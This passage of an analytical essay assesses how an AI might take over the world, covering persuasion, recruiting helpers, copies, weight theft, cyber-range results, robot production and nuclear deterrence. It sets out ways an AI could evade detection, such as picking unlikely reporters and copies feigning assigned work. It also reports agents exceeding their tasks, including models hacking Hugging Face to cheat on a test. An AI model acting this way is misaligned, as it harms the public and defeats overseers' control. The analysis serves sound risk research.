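Reaching people is a more serious obstacle to persuading a whole population. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that studies pay too little attention to how many people see a message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that winning one vote would cost about $48 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. It assumed that each conversation had an effect of five percentage points, so $48 per vote means about $2.40 per conversation, of which computing accounts for five cents. Most of the rest is presumably the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot about politics, and a more intelligent chatbot wouldn't necessarily make them want to.

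Prior commitments probably limit persuasion too, but the experiments provide little evidence about strong ones. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who initially disagreed, but it is easier to change someone's opinion about a policy than to get them to break an oath, give up a career or risk prison.

Distrust of AI gives people limited protection against being persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read policy messages that changed their views by 9.74 points on average, and telling them that an AI had written the message made no significant difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's instructions does make a difference. In that study, 1,500 British adults talked to the same persuasive chatbot after seeing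 no notice, a notice that it was an AI, or a notice that also quoted its instructions to persuade them and to hide that goal.

| What participants saw | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| Notice that it was an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same notice, plus its aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Nearly everyone in all three groups already knew that they were talking to an AI, so labeling it as one gave them no new information. Learning the chatbot's aim halved its persuasive effect. A government that exposed a hostile AI's plans might achieve a similar reduction, perhaps a larger one, because the people it warned would have far more to lose than in a policy debate. But the chatbot still shifted the opinions of people who had just read that it would try to persuade them and hide that it was doing so. A hostile AI would not publish its instructions, so someone would first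 have to discover its aims.

Counter-persuasion is the least tested of these limits. Nobody argued against the AI in any of these experiments, whereas in a real conflict governments, journalists and other AI systems would reply to it. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to filter out manipulative messages. Such defences might work well against a campaign aimed at millions of people, because someone would notice it and publish a rebuttal. A months-long private conversation with one lonely official would be much harder to counter.

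The evidence gives us little reason to think that an AI could persuade a united public to surrender, and far less reason to think that every person in an important position could resist it.

### Paid and willing helpers

Some people would help an AI without being deceived. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union secrets of the atomic bomb because he was a communist. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the names of the agency's Soviet agents for about $2.5 million. Both men knew whom they were helping and worked in institutions that were trying hard to prevent espionage.

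An AI could find people willing to help it for various reasons. A technician might run experiments for money, and someone who thought machines should replace humanity might do so for nothing. Ambitious politicians or generals might accept its help in seizing power. An official might give an AI more freedom than the rules allowed because it promised an advantage over a rival country. Governments could also make such bargains openly.

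Warning these people about the AI's intentions would do little to stop them, because they would already know. They may also be the easiest to persuade, since the conversations in the petition experiments worked best on people who already sympathised, though signing a petition is a much smaller step than committing treason.

The AI's main difficulty would be finding willing helpers before someone reported it. Suppose it approaches people one at a time, a fraction w of them agree to help, a fraction r report it to someone who takes the report seriously, and the rest do nothing. The chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

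P = w / (w + r)

Suppose an AI asks people for help one at a time until someone either agrees or reports it. If one person in a thousand would help and one in ten would report it, its chance of finding a helper before being reported is about 1%. If the AI could use public posts and leaked messages to pick out a group in which one in ten would help and one in twenty would report it, the chance would rise to 67%. These fractions are invented, but they show why an AI might gain more from choosing the right people than from being more persuasive. Institutions can lower its chances by making it easy to report an approach and by rewarding people who do.

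Willing helpers also have their own aims. A general who uses an AI to seize power expects to rule afterwards, and a paid technician can take the money and go to the police. Few would knowingly help with a takeover that left them powerless too. The AI would have to deceive them about how the plan would end, or keep them loyal until it no longer needed human labour.

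## Copies, money and attacks on computer networks

An AI could copy itself to get helpers whose aims were much closer to its own than any person's. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that hundreds of millions of AIs working together could defeat all of humanity even if each was only about as capable as a person. He compared them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

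### Hundreds of millions of copies

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing a transformative AI would need. He assumed that training the first human-level AI, in about 2036, would take 10³⁰ operations, and that each copy would then need 10¹⁴ operations per second. After training, the same amount of computing could therefore pay for

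10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to

10¹⁶ / (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million years of work

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one, and would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected them to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less hardware. The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing each one needs, and he assumed about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. If each copy needed ten times as much computing and training needed the same amount, there would be about 30 million copies.

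More recent figures suggest that the number of copies would grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a task to about a third. Together these reduce the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. If that continued after 2036, the same budget would pay for 1.2 billion copies in 2037 and nearly 5 billion in 2038, about as many as there are people of working age.

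Today's prices provide a check on the starting figure. In late 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems, had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated computer network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That is about $11 an hour, or $96,000 for a year of continuous work. At this price, 300 million copies would cost about $29 trillion a year, close to the annual output of the United States. If the price fell fourfold each year, they would cost about $7 billion a year after six years.

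Hundreds of millions of copies are therefore too expensive now but could be affordable before 2036 if the trend holds. However, a human-level AI might need far more computing power than GPT-6.2 Astra. Genewein and colleagues also caution that developers may use much of the new computing power for research, and that older, cheaper models may not be enough against an opponent who has the latest ones.

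### Who owns the hardware

Karnofsky's 300 million copies would run on computers owned by the developer or by a company that rents them out. He accepted that people could shut down or attack the few sites that held most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need what he called a headquarters, where they could run computers and factories safely. Human allies might buy the property for them, so that its legal owners were people. Alternatively, the copies might stay on a company's servers and only appear to be doing their assigned work.

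The argument also assumes that the copies would all side against humanity. Karnofsky didn't try to show that they would, though he thought it reasonably likely if developers built them in similar ways. Copies of one model would share its weaknesses as well as its aims, so a trick that worked on one copy, like the ring attack on KataGo, would probably work on millions.

Secrecy gets harder as the number of copies grows. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of exposing the plan, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of N copies exposes it is then

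P = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N

The chance of exposure is about 0.01% for 100 copies and 63% for a million, and exposure is practically certain for 300 million. Real copies might all avoid the same mistakes, which would make the risk lower than the formula gives, or they might all make the same mistakes at once. Even so, an AI that needed hundreds of millions of copies to win would have to get through a long period in which it had enough copies to be noticed but was too weak to defend itself.

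Karnofsky expected some warning signs but doubted that people would act on them in time, because civil wars and revolutions often break out quickly once one side sees its chance. A reader replied that civil wars divide people with competing interests, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so would have a reason to unite. The reader admitted that humanity's record of solving global problems together is far from perfect.

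### Growing without permission

An AI could end up outside its developer's control if someone stole its weights (the numbers that determine what a model can do) or if it copied them out itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts. Participants worried that many AI companies protected their weights little better than a university or a start-up would.

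Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody has to steal it, and no one can recall the copies afterwards. AISI found that such models lagged the best ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in 2025 and by less in its later tests. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps in ability.

The AI would then have to pay for computing. At the 2026 price, $1 million would keep about ten copies running for a year. To grow, each copy would have to earn more than it cost. Let c be a copy's monthly cost and e its monthly earnings, and suppose the AI spends everything it earns on more copies. Their number is then multiplied by e/c each month, so growing from n copies to N takes

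T = ln(N/n) / ln(e/c) months

Going from 100 copies to a million would take about eight years if earnings were 10% above costs, and just over a year if they were twice the costs.

An AI may find it difficult to sustain high profit margins. Genewein and colleagues expect the kind of mental work that AI can already do to become a commodity, with many interchangeable suppliers. Law-abiding companies would then sell this labour for little more than it cost them, and an AI working in secret couldn't charge more. To earn higher margins, it would need to do something its competitors couldn't or wouldn't, such as trade more skilfully or steal. It could use stolen computing power for free, but only until the owner noticed.

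The supply of chips would also limit its growth. One hundred copies would cost about $800,000 a month, which a front company might be able to spend without attracting much attention. A million would cost about $8 billion a month. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and a handful own most of the large data centres, so a customer of that size would have to negotiate with suppliers who wanted to know its identity. Hacking ordinary office computers would not help much, because most lack the memory and processors to run a large model.

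Identity and payment checks matter more at the start. Banks have to identify their customers, and they can freeze accounts or sometimes reverse transfers. Cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, can demand proof of identity. Cryptocurrency avoids the banks, but many suppliers won't take it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises online services to limit new accounts and require strong authentication. The article also mentions criminals who already get access to AI models through illegal resellers. A human accomplice could also pass most identity checks for the AI, so these controls would probably delay a small operation rather than stop it.

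### Simulated attacks

An AI that broke into other people's systems could steal money and computing power instead of earning them, and tests have shown that models are rapidly getting better at breaking in. AISI measures this skill with "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an entire attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

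In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. The model completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the increase could be due to chance, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment and that no model had finished before.

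Both ranges were easy targets. The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders and lacked the usual defensive software. Setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models succeeded in every completed run. The table combines these results with the run counts in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

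| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

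The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The models ran their own experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to the Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The test still had large gaps. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and a configuration mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Zorz reports that the range had automated protection on its machines but no person or AI responding to the attack, and that one important Windows defence was off. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. Peter Haigh, an NCSC official, said the results did not prove that AI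 could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or avoid a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

The missing security team could make a great difference. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that someone acts on in time. The chance of finishing without being stopped is 0.95³², or about 19%. It rises to 72% if the chance of such an alarm is 1% per step, and falls to 3% if it is 10%. No published AISI result shows which of these alarm rates is closest for the newest models. Defenders also have to respond before the attack finishes, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours would fit between the end of one working day and the start of the next.

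### Attacks on real systems

Participants at the 2025 meeting thought that AI had so far changed cyberattacks only gradually, because criminals were making plenty of money with their old methods. That judgement now looks dated, as the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, and people were directing many of these attacks.

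One of the most serious attacks disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though the investigation was unfinished. Payments continued as normal while the department restored the services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the wider wave of AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and that AI had mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

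AI agents have also reached real systems without anyone asking them to. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that agents in one of AISI's own tests went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people, and that other organisations had similar incidents that year. These agents had no known plan to take over anything, but the incidents make it harder to assume that an AI would need human permission to begin an attack.

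### Disruption and lasting control

Breaking into a network is much easier than keeping control of it. The owners can disconnect, erase or replace the machines, so an intruder keeps control only while the owners don't know about the break-in or need the machines too much to switch them off. How much of the damage the owners can undo depends on what the intruder did.

| Attack | How defenders can respond | What they may not recover |
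|---|---|---|
| Deleting or locking data | Restore it from backups | Work done since the last backup |
| Hidden access to a network | Isolate and rebuild the affected machines | Anything the intruder has already copied |
| Disabling automated controls | Operate equipment by hand | Speed and efficiency |
| Stealing secrets or model weights | Change passwords and plans | The secrecy of what was stolen |
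| Destroying equipment | Repair or replace it | Months of use, and any lives lost |

Backups help only if the attacker can't reach them. In 2017 the malware NotPetya wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk, which reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The recovery depended partly on luck, because the only intact copy of a crucial database was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the malware could reach it. Defenders also have to fix the weakness that let the attacker in, or the restored system may fail again.

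An AI with many copies could try to make disruption last by attacking faster than people could recover. If it disables a organisations per day and each takes D days to recover, the number out of action at any time settles at

organisations down = a × D

If an AI successfully attacked 20 organisations a day and each took ten days to recover, 200 would be down at any one time. That number would fall to 40 if recovery took two days, and rise to 1,000 if shortages of specialists and spare parts stretched recovery to 50 days. Coordinated institutions could share specialists and send them first to hospitals, power companies and banks. If organisations competed for specialists instead, the most important ones might have to wait.

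Disabling even a thousand organisations would not give the AI control of a country. It could stop people from using their computers, but that would not let it direct what they did instead, and it might cut off the electricity and data centres it needed. Theft would serve it better, because stolen money could pay for computing, and stolen weights or secrets would stay useful after the owners had rebuilt their network. The AI might therefore gain more from a quiet intrusion than from a conspicuous one.

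Some services can keep running without their computers. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours, although the automated controls took months to repair. They could do this because the company still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them. A power company that relied on AI and got rid of both would have to repair its computers before it could restore power.

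## Weapons, factories and the need for human labour

To achieve more than disruption, an AI would have to control machines in the physical world and eventually keep them running without the people who run them now. How much control it would need depends on whether its goal is to rule people or kill them all.

### RAND's extinction study

In 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* at RAND, an American research organisation. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change,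 and counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Nine countries hold just over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched all of them, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. In the full report, they still take seriously the danger that an AI might deceive the people who can order a launch, or take control of the weapons itself. Either could cause catastrophic, widespread disruption.

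A pandemic was a more plausible route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought engineered pathogens could probably be deadlier than that, but an AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves when they heard about the outbreak.

Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make far stronger greenhouse gases, and a few hundred megatons of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer notes that this is less than the mass of plastic people make each year. That quantity is therefore feasible, but producing it would take an enormous industry, which the AI would have to hide from international monitors.

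Two of the three threats could therefore cause extinction in principle, though Vermeer calls every scenario immensely challenging to carry out. The team identified four things an AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems behind the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
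- the ability to continue without people, because it would still have to kill the survivors after society collapsed.

An AI would need to meet all four of these requirements, but meeting one makes the others more likely. An AI that could hide a chemical industry from inspectors, for example, would probably also be good at gaining control of one. Giving each requirement a modest probability and multiplying the four together would therefore underestimate the AI's chance of meeting them all.

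### Control before extinction

Critics of the study objected that an AI would not need to kill everyone in a single campaign. Conquerors usually use just enough force to end resistance. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained similar control over the whole world could cause human extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

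RAND was discussing extinction by direct attack, the most severe outcome. Its critics were discussing takeover, the next most severe, which could later lead to extinction. Both could be right, because we can infer very little about how hard it would be to rule people from how hard it would be to kill them all.

The Dutch example makes takeover look easier than it would be for an AI. Germany had an army in the country to enforce the surrender, while an AI would need human collaborators or machines to do the same. The occupation also ended after five years, when Allied armies defeated Germany, so it would not count as a lasting takeover. But if an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside power left to intervene.

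*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail, and that evidence for one step does not support the rest. This is a fair demand on RAND's critics, who say more about what an AI could do once it had control than about how it would gain control.

They also argue that a catastrophe doesn't require hostile intentions, which casts doubt on RAND's first requirement. RAND found that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, but it was considering attacks on a world that people still ran. After a takeover, an AI might expand its industry for an unrelated purpose until heat and pollution made the planet uninhabitable for people.

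Of RAND's requirements, the fourth most clearly separates takeover from extinction. An AI that depends on people to run its power stations can't kill them all without shutting itself down, but it might still be able to rule them. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at the research organisation METR, thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while still needing people for important physical work.

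### What self-sufficiency involves

AI systems are self-sufficient if they can keep their own power, chips and machines running without human labour. Under a demanding test that Cotra proposed in January 2026, they would have to be able to go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Power would be the most urgent problem. Data centres usually store only a few days' fuel for their backup generators, so the AI would almost immediately have to keep fuel deliveries going, repair broken power lines and balance electricity supply with demand. It would also need robots to fix cooling pumps, replace failed servers and maintain the buildings.

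Chips would give it more time. Suppose a tenth of its chips failed every year and it couldn't make new ones. After t years the fraction still working would be

0.9^t

which is 59% after five years and 35% after ten. The AI could make up for some of the losses by shrinking its models so that more copies fitted on each chip, though Cotra expects such savings to run out eventually.

To replace the chips, the AI would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines and install the finished chips in data centres. Every machine in this process needs spare parts, and the factories that make those parts need machines of their own. The AI would also have to mine and transport copper and many other materials, and build the robots that did all this work.

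Some of the necessary knowledge has never been written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debated how much this matters. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable system could work out the rest by trial and error. Her second point is weaker, because trial and error in a chip factory takes time however intelligent the experimenter is.

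Cotra thinks that AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and possibly within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of it never happening. They disagree partly about whether today's robots are limited more by their brains or their bodies. Cotra suspects the brains, which AI research is already improving. Lee points out that the human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, and that the human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth buying.

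Lee also expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, because that will be cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Someone would still have to be at a mine in Chile, for example, to do the 1% that the machines couldn't. If he is right, an almost fully automated economy could still stop without people.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to measure and track this number because it greatly affects whether AI could take over. An AI that needed ten million workers across many countries would have great difficulty forcing them all to work if they refused, but one that needed a few hundred might manage with volunteers and people it could threaten. Lee thinks AI could direct willing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them.

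### How fast robots could multiply

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates current robot production. The doubling times come from the trend between 2022 and 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Industrial arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
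| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The figure for humanoid robots is the least reliable guide to the future. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work. Manufacturers' plans are no more reliable. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Tesla alone planned to make 5,000 humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026.

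Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Even if robot makers bought every reducer now produced, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Given these limits, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

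Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reached a much higher number in 2025 by looking at car factories. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing about 1,500 kg, and a humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If converted factories could turn half as much material into robots as they now turn into cars, they would make

90 million × 1,500 × 0.5 / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

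Todd rounded this to a billion and thought the conversion might take less than five years. Without the car factories, production would take about 17 years to grow from 10,000 to a billion if it doubled every year. He guessed that help from a superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. In the forum discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, Kokotajlo guessed that production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence.

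Todd's calculation counts kilograms of material and leaves out the parts that are hard to make, which he partly acknowledges when he says another component might become the bottleneck. Denain and Rivière's humanoid needs six reducers of one common type, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. A billion robots would need 6 billion, or 2,000 times current annual output. Five years therefore looks very optimistic with human engineers, and one year would require almost everything to work the first time. But Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and engineers, so we can't tell from their figures how fast a superintelligence could scale up production.

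An AI that only wanted to become self-sufficient would need far fewer than a billion robots. A robot working around the clock would put in 8,760 hours a year, against about 2,000 for a person, so each could replace roughly 4.4 workers. Replacing 30 million people would take about 7 million robots, which is within a year's production on Denain and Rivière's plausible estimate for 2030. The robots' ability to do every job and keep working without constant repairs is therefore more important than the number that factories could make.

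### How fast industry could grow

Robots would let industry expand without waiting for more workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculated how fast a fully automated economy could grow using existing technology. He started from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A steelworks needs ore and electricity, for example, and a power station needs steel and machinery. He then used a method developed by von Neumann to find the mix of industries that could copy itself fastest.

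The robots themselves would pay for themselves very quickly. If one costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, it produces about $263,000 of work a year and earns back its price in six weeks. The economy as a whole would take much longer to double, because the robots would also need new factories, mines and power stations. If output grows at a continuous rate g per year, then

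doubling time = ln 2 / g

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's more technical account, gives g as 0.788 when factories run at emergency levels and reinvest everything they make. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.788, or about 0.88 years. The table shows how the doubling time changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, factories at emergency levels | About 11 months |
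| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, factories keep today's hours | Just over two years |

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought made a similar estimate in 2025. All these figures are for an economy already organised for growth. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines, so Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

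Many economists doubt that anything like this will happen. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links" hold growth back because, when production needs many different tasks, the ones that improve slowly limit the gain from the others. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all production, including making more machines. The two results are compatible, since the explosion depends on complete or very nearly complete automation. As of July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* found no decisive evidence of a transformation. Readers of Binder's work also disputed whether chip production could expand fast enough. He replied that chips are only a small share of the equipment such an economy needs, but admitted that he hadn't examined the industry in detail.

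Binder answers the weak-links argument by saying that people freed from other work could do whatever the machines couldn't. If one task in 20 still needed a person, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. That works as an argument about growth, but it doesn't show that AI could do without people, because the larger economy would still stop if the people doing those tasks stopped working.

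An AI fighting coordinated institutions could hardly build such an economy in secret, because that would take mines, power stations and several years. People are much more likely to build it themselves. Binder points out that automated industry would be enormously profitable and that countries would fear falling behind, because a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. An automated economy would also make weapons without defence workers and need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. An AI that waited until companies and armies had automated would have much less left to build.

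### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons might still protect a country whose opponent had better AI and far more factories. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani explain that deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate even after a nuclear attack. According to Lawfare, whether AI breaks deterrence matters more than which country develops human-level AI first.

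Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could find and destroy all the weapons, disable the networks that carry the order to use them, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the danger more seriously and describes what destroying all the weapons would require. The attacker would have to stop the other side from launching as soon as its sensors detected the attack. It would also have to track every submarine in real time and destroy them all within minutes, since a single submarine can carry hundreds of warheads. China and Russia also have mobile launchers, which they can disperse during a crisis.

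Even a very high chance of success against each weapon leaves a considerable risk. Suppose the defender has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is

0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 33%

With a 99.9% chance for each, it rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. In practice the chances would not be independent. A new way of seeing through seawater might reveal every submarine at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by retired general John Shanahan, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it could retaliate. But if the method had a flaw, it might miss all of them, and the attacker would have no safe way to find out beforehand.

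Attacking the command networks looks more promising for an AI that is good at hacking. The summary of *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* calls it perhaps the most plausible route, since a bunker 700 metres underground is safe from missiles but still has to communicate with its forces. A cyberattack might only need to delay the order to retaliate long enough for the attacker to destroy the launchers and submarines. But the attacker couldn't test it on the real network without risking an accidental war. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that states can keep these systems separate from other networks, and that even an early superintelligence would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. Hackers also couldn't alter the sealed letters carried on British submarines, in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the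 government has been destroyed.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. This seems right for an attacker that values its own cities. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms every defence. Nobody can rule this out, but if the weapon were untested, its owner still couldn't be certain that a strike would succeed.

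Deterrence works less well against an AI that has no country, because its opponents would have to threaten the data centres and power stations it used, many of which might be in their own countries. Until it became self-sufficient, such an AI would still have reason to avoid a nuclear war, which would destroy the electricity supply and kill the workers it depended on. That reason would be weaker after it became self-sufficient, and would not apply at all to an AI that didn't care about its own survival.

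An AI could also avoid giving anyone a reason to launch a nuclear strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes an attacker that weakens a state in many small steps, or manipulates its decisions, so that no single step seems worth a nuclear war. A government that handed over its ports, factories and power stations one contract at a time might never reach a point where its missiles were useful.

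Fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous even if the strike would fail. A state that feared losing its weapons in an attack would have more reason to automate its launch decisions, because an automated system could respond before the missiles landed. Doing so would make its arsenal easier for a hostile AI to reach.

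## How governments and companies would detect and respond

A state that automates its launch decisions does so because people respond slowly, and slow responses would be a problem in any conflict with an AI. Before institutions can react together, they have to notice that something is wrong, find out who is behind it, agree on what to do and then do it. If they take these steps in order,

response lag = time to notice + time to attribute + time to agree + time to act

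A slow response matters more when the AI's operation grows quickly. If a hidden operation doubles in size every ten days, it will be 8 times as large after 30 days and 512 times as large after 90. Institutions that take three months to respond instead of one will therefore face an operation 64 times as large.

### Noticing

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the models were after secret information that would help them cheat on a test, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). They had no known plan to take over anything, but the attack forced two companies to respond to an unknown AI opponent, and we have dates for most of the steps they took.

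The dates in the table come from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Geo.tv's *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a reconstruction by the blogger thezvi, *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*.

| Date | What happened | Days from the start of the attack |
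|---|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI's models reach the open internet and a team there notices | 46 before |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it without knowing who was responsible | 5 |
| By 20 July | OpenAI traces it to its own models | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account | 46 |

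Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work within 13 hours. Any defence that required the two companies to compare findings would therefore have come too late.

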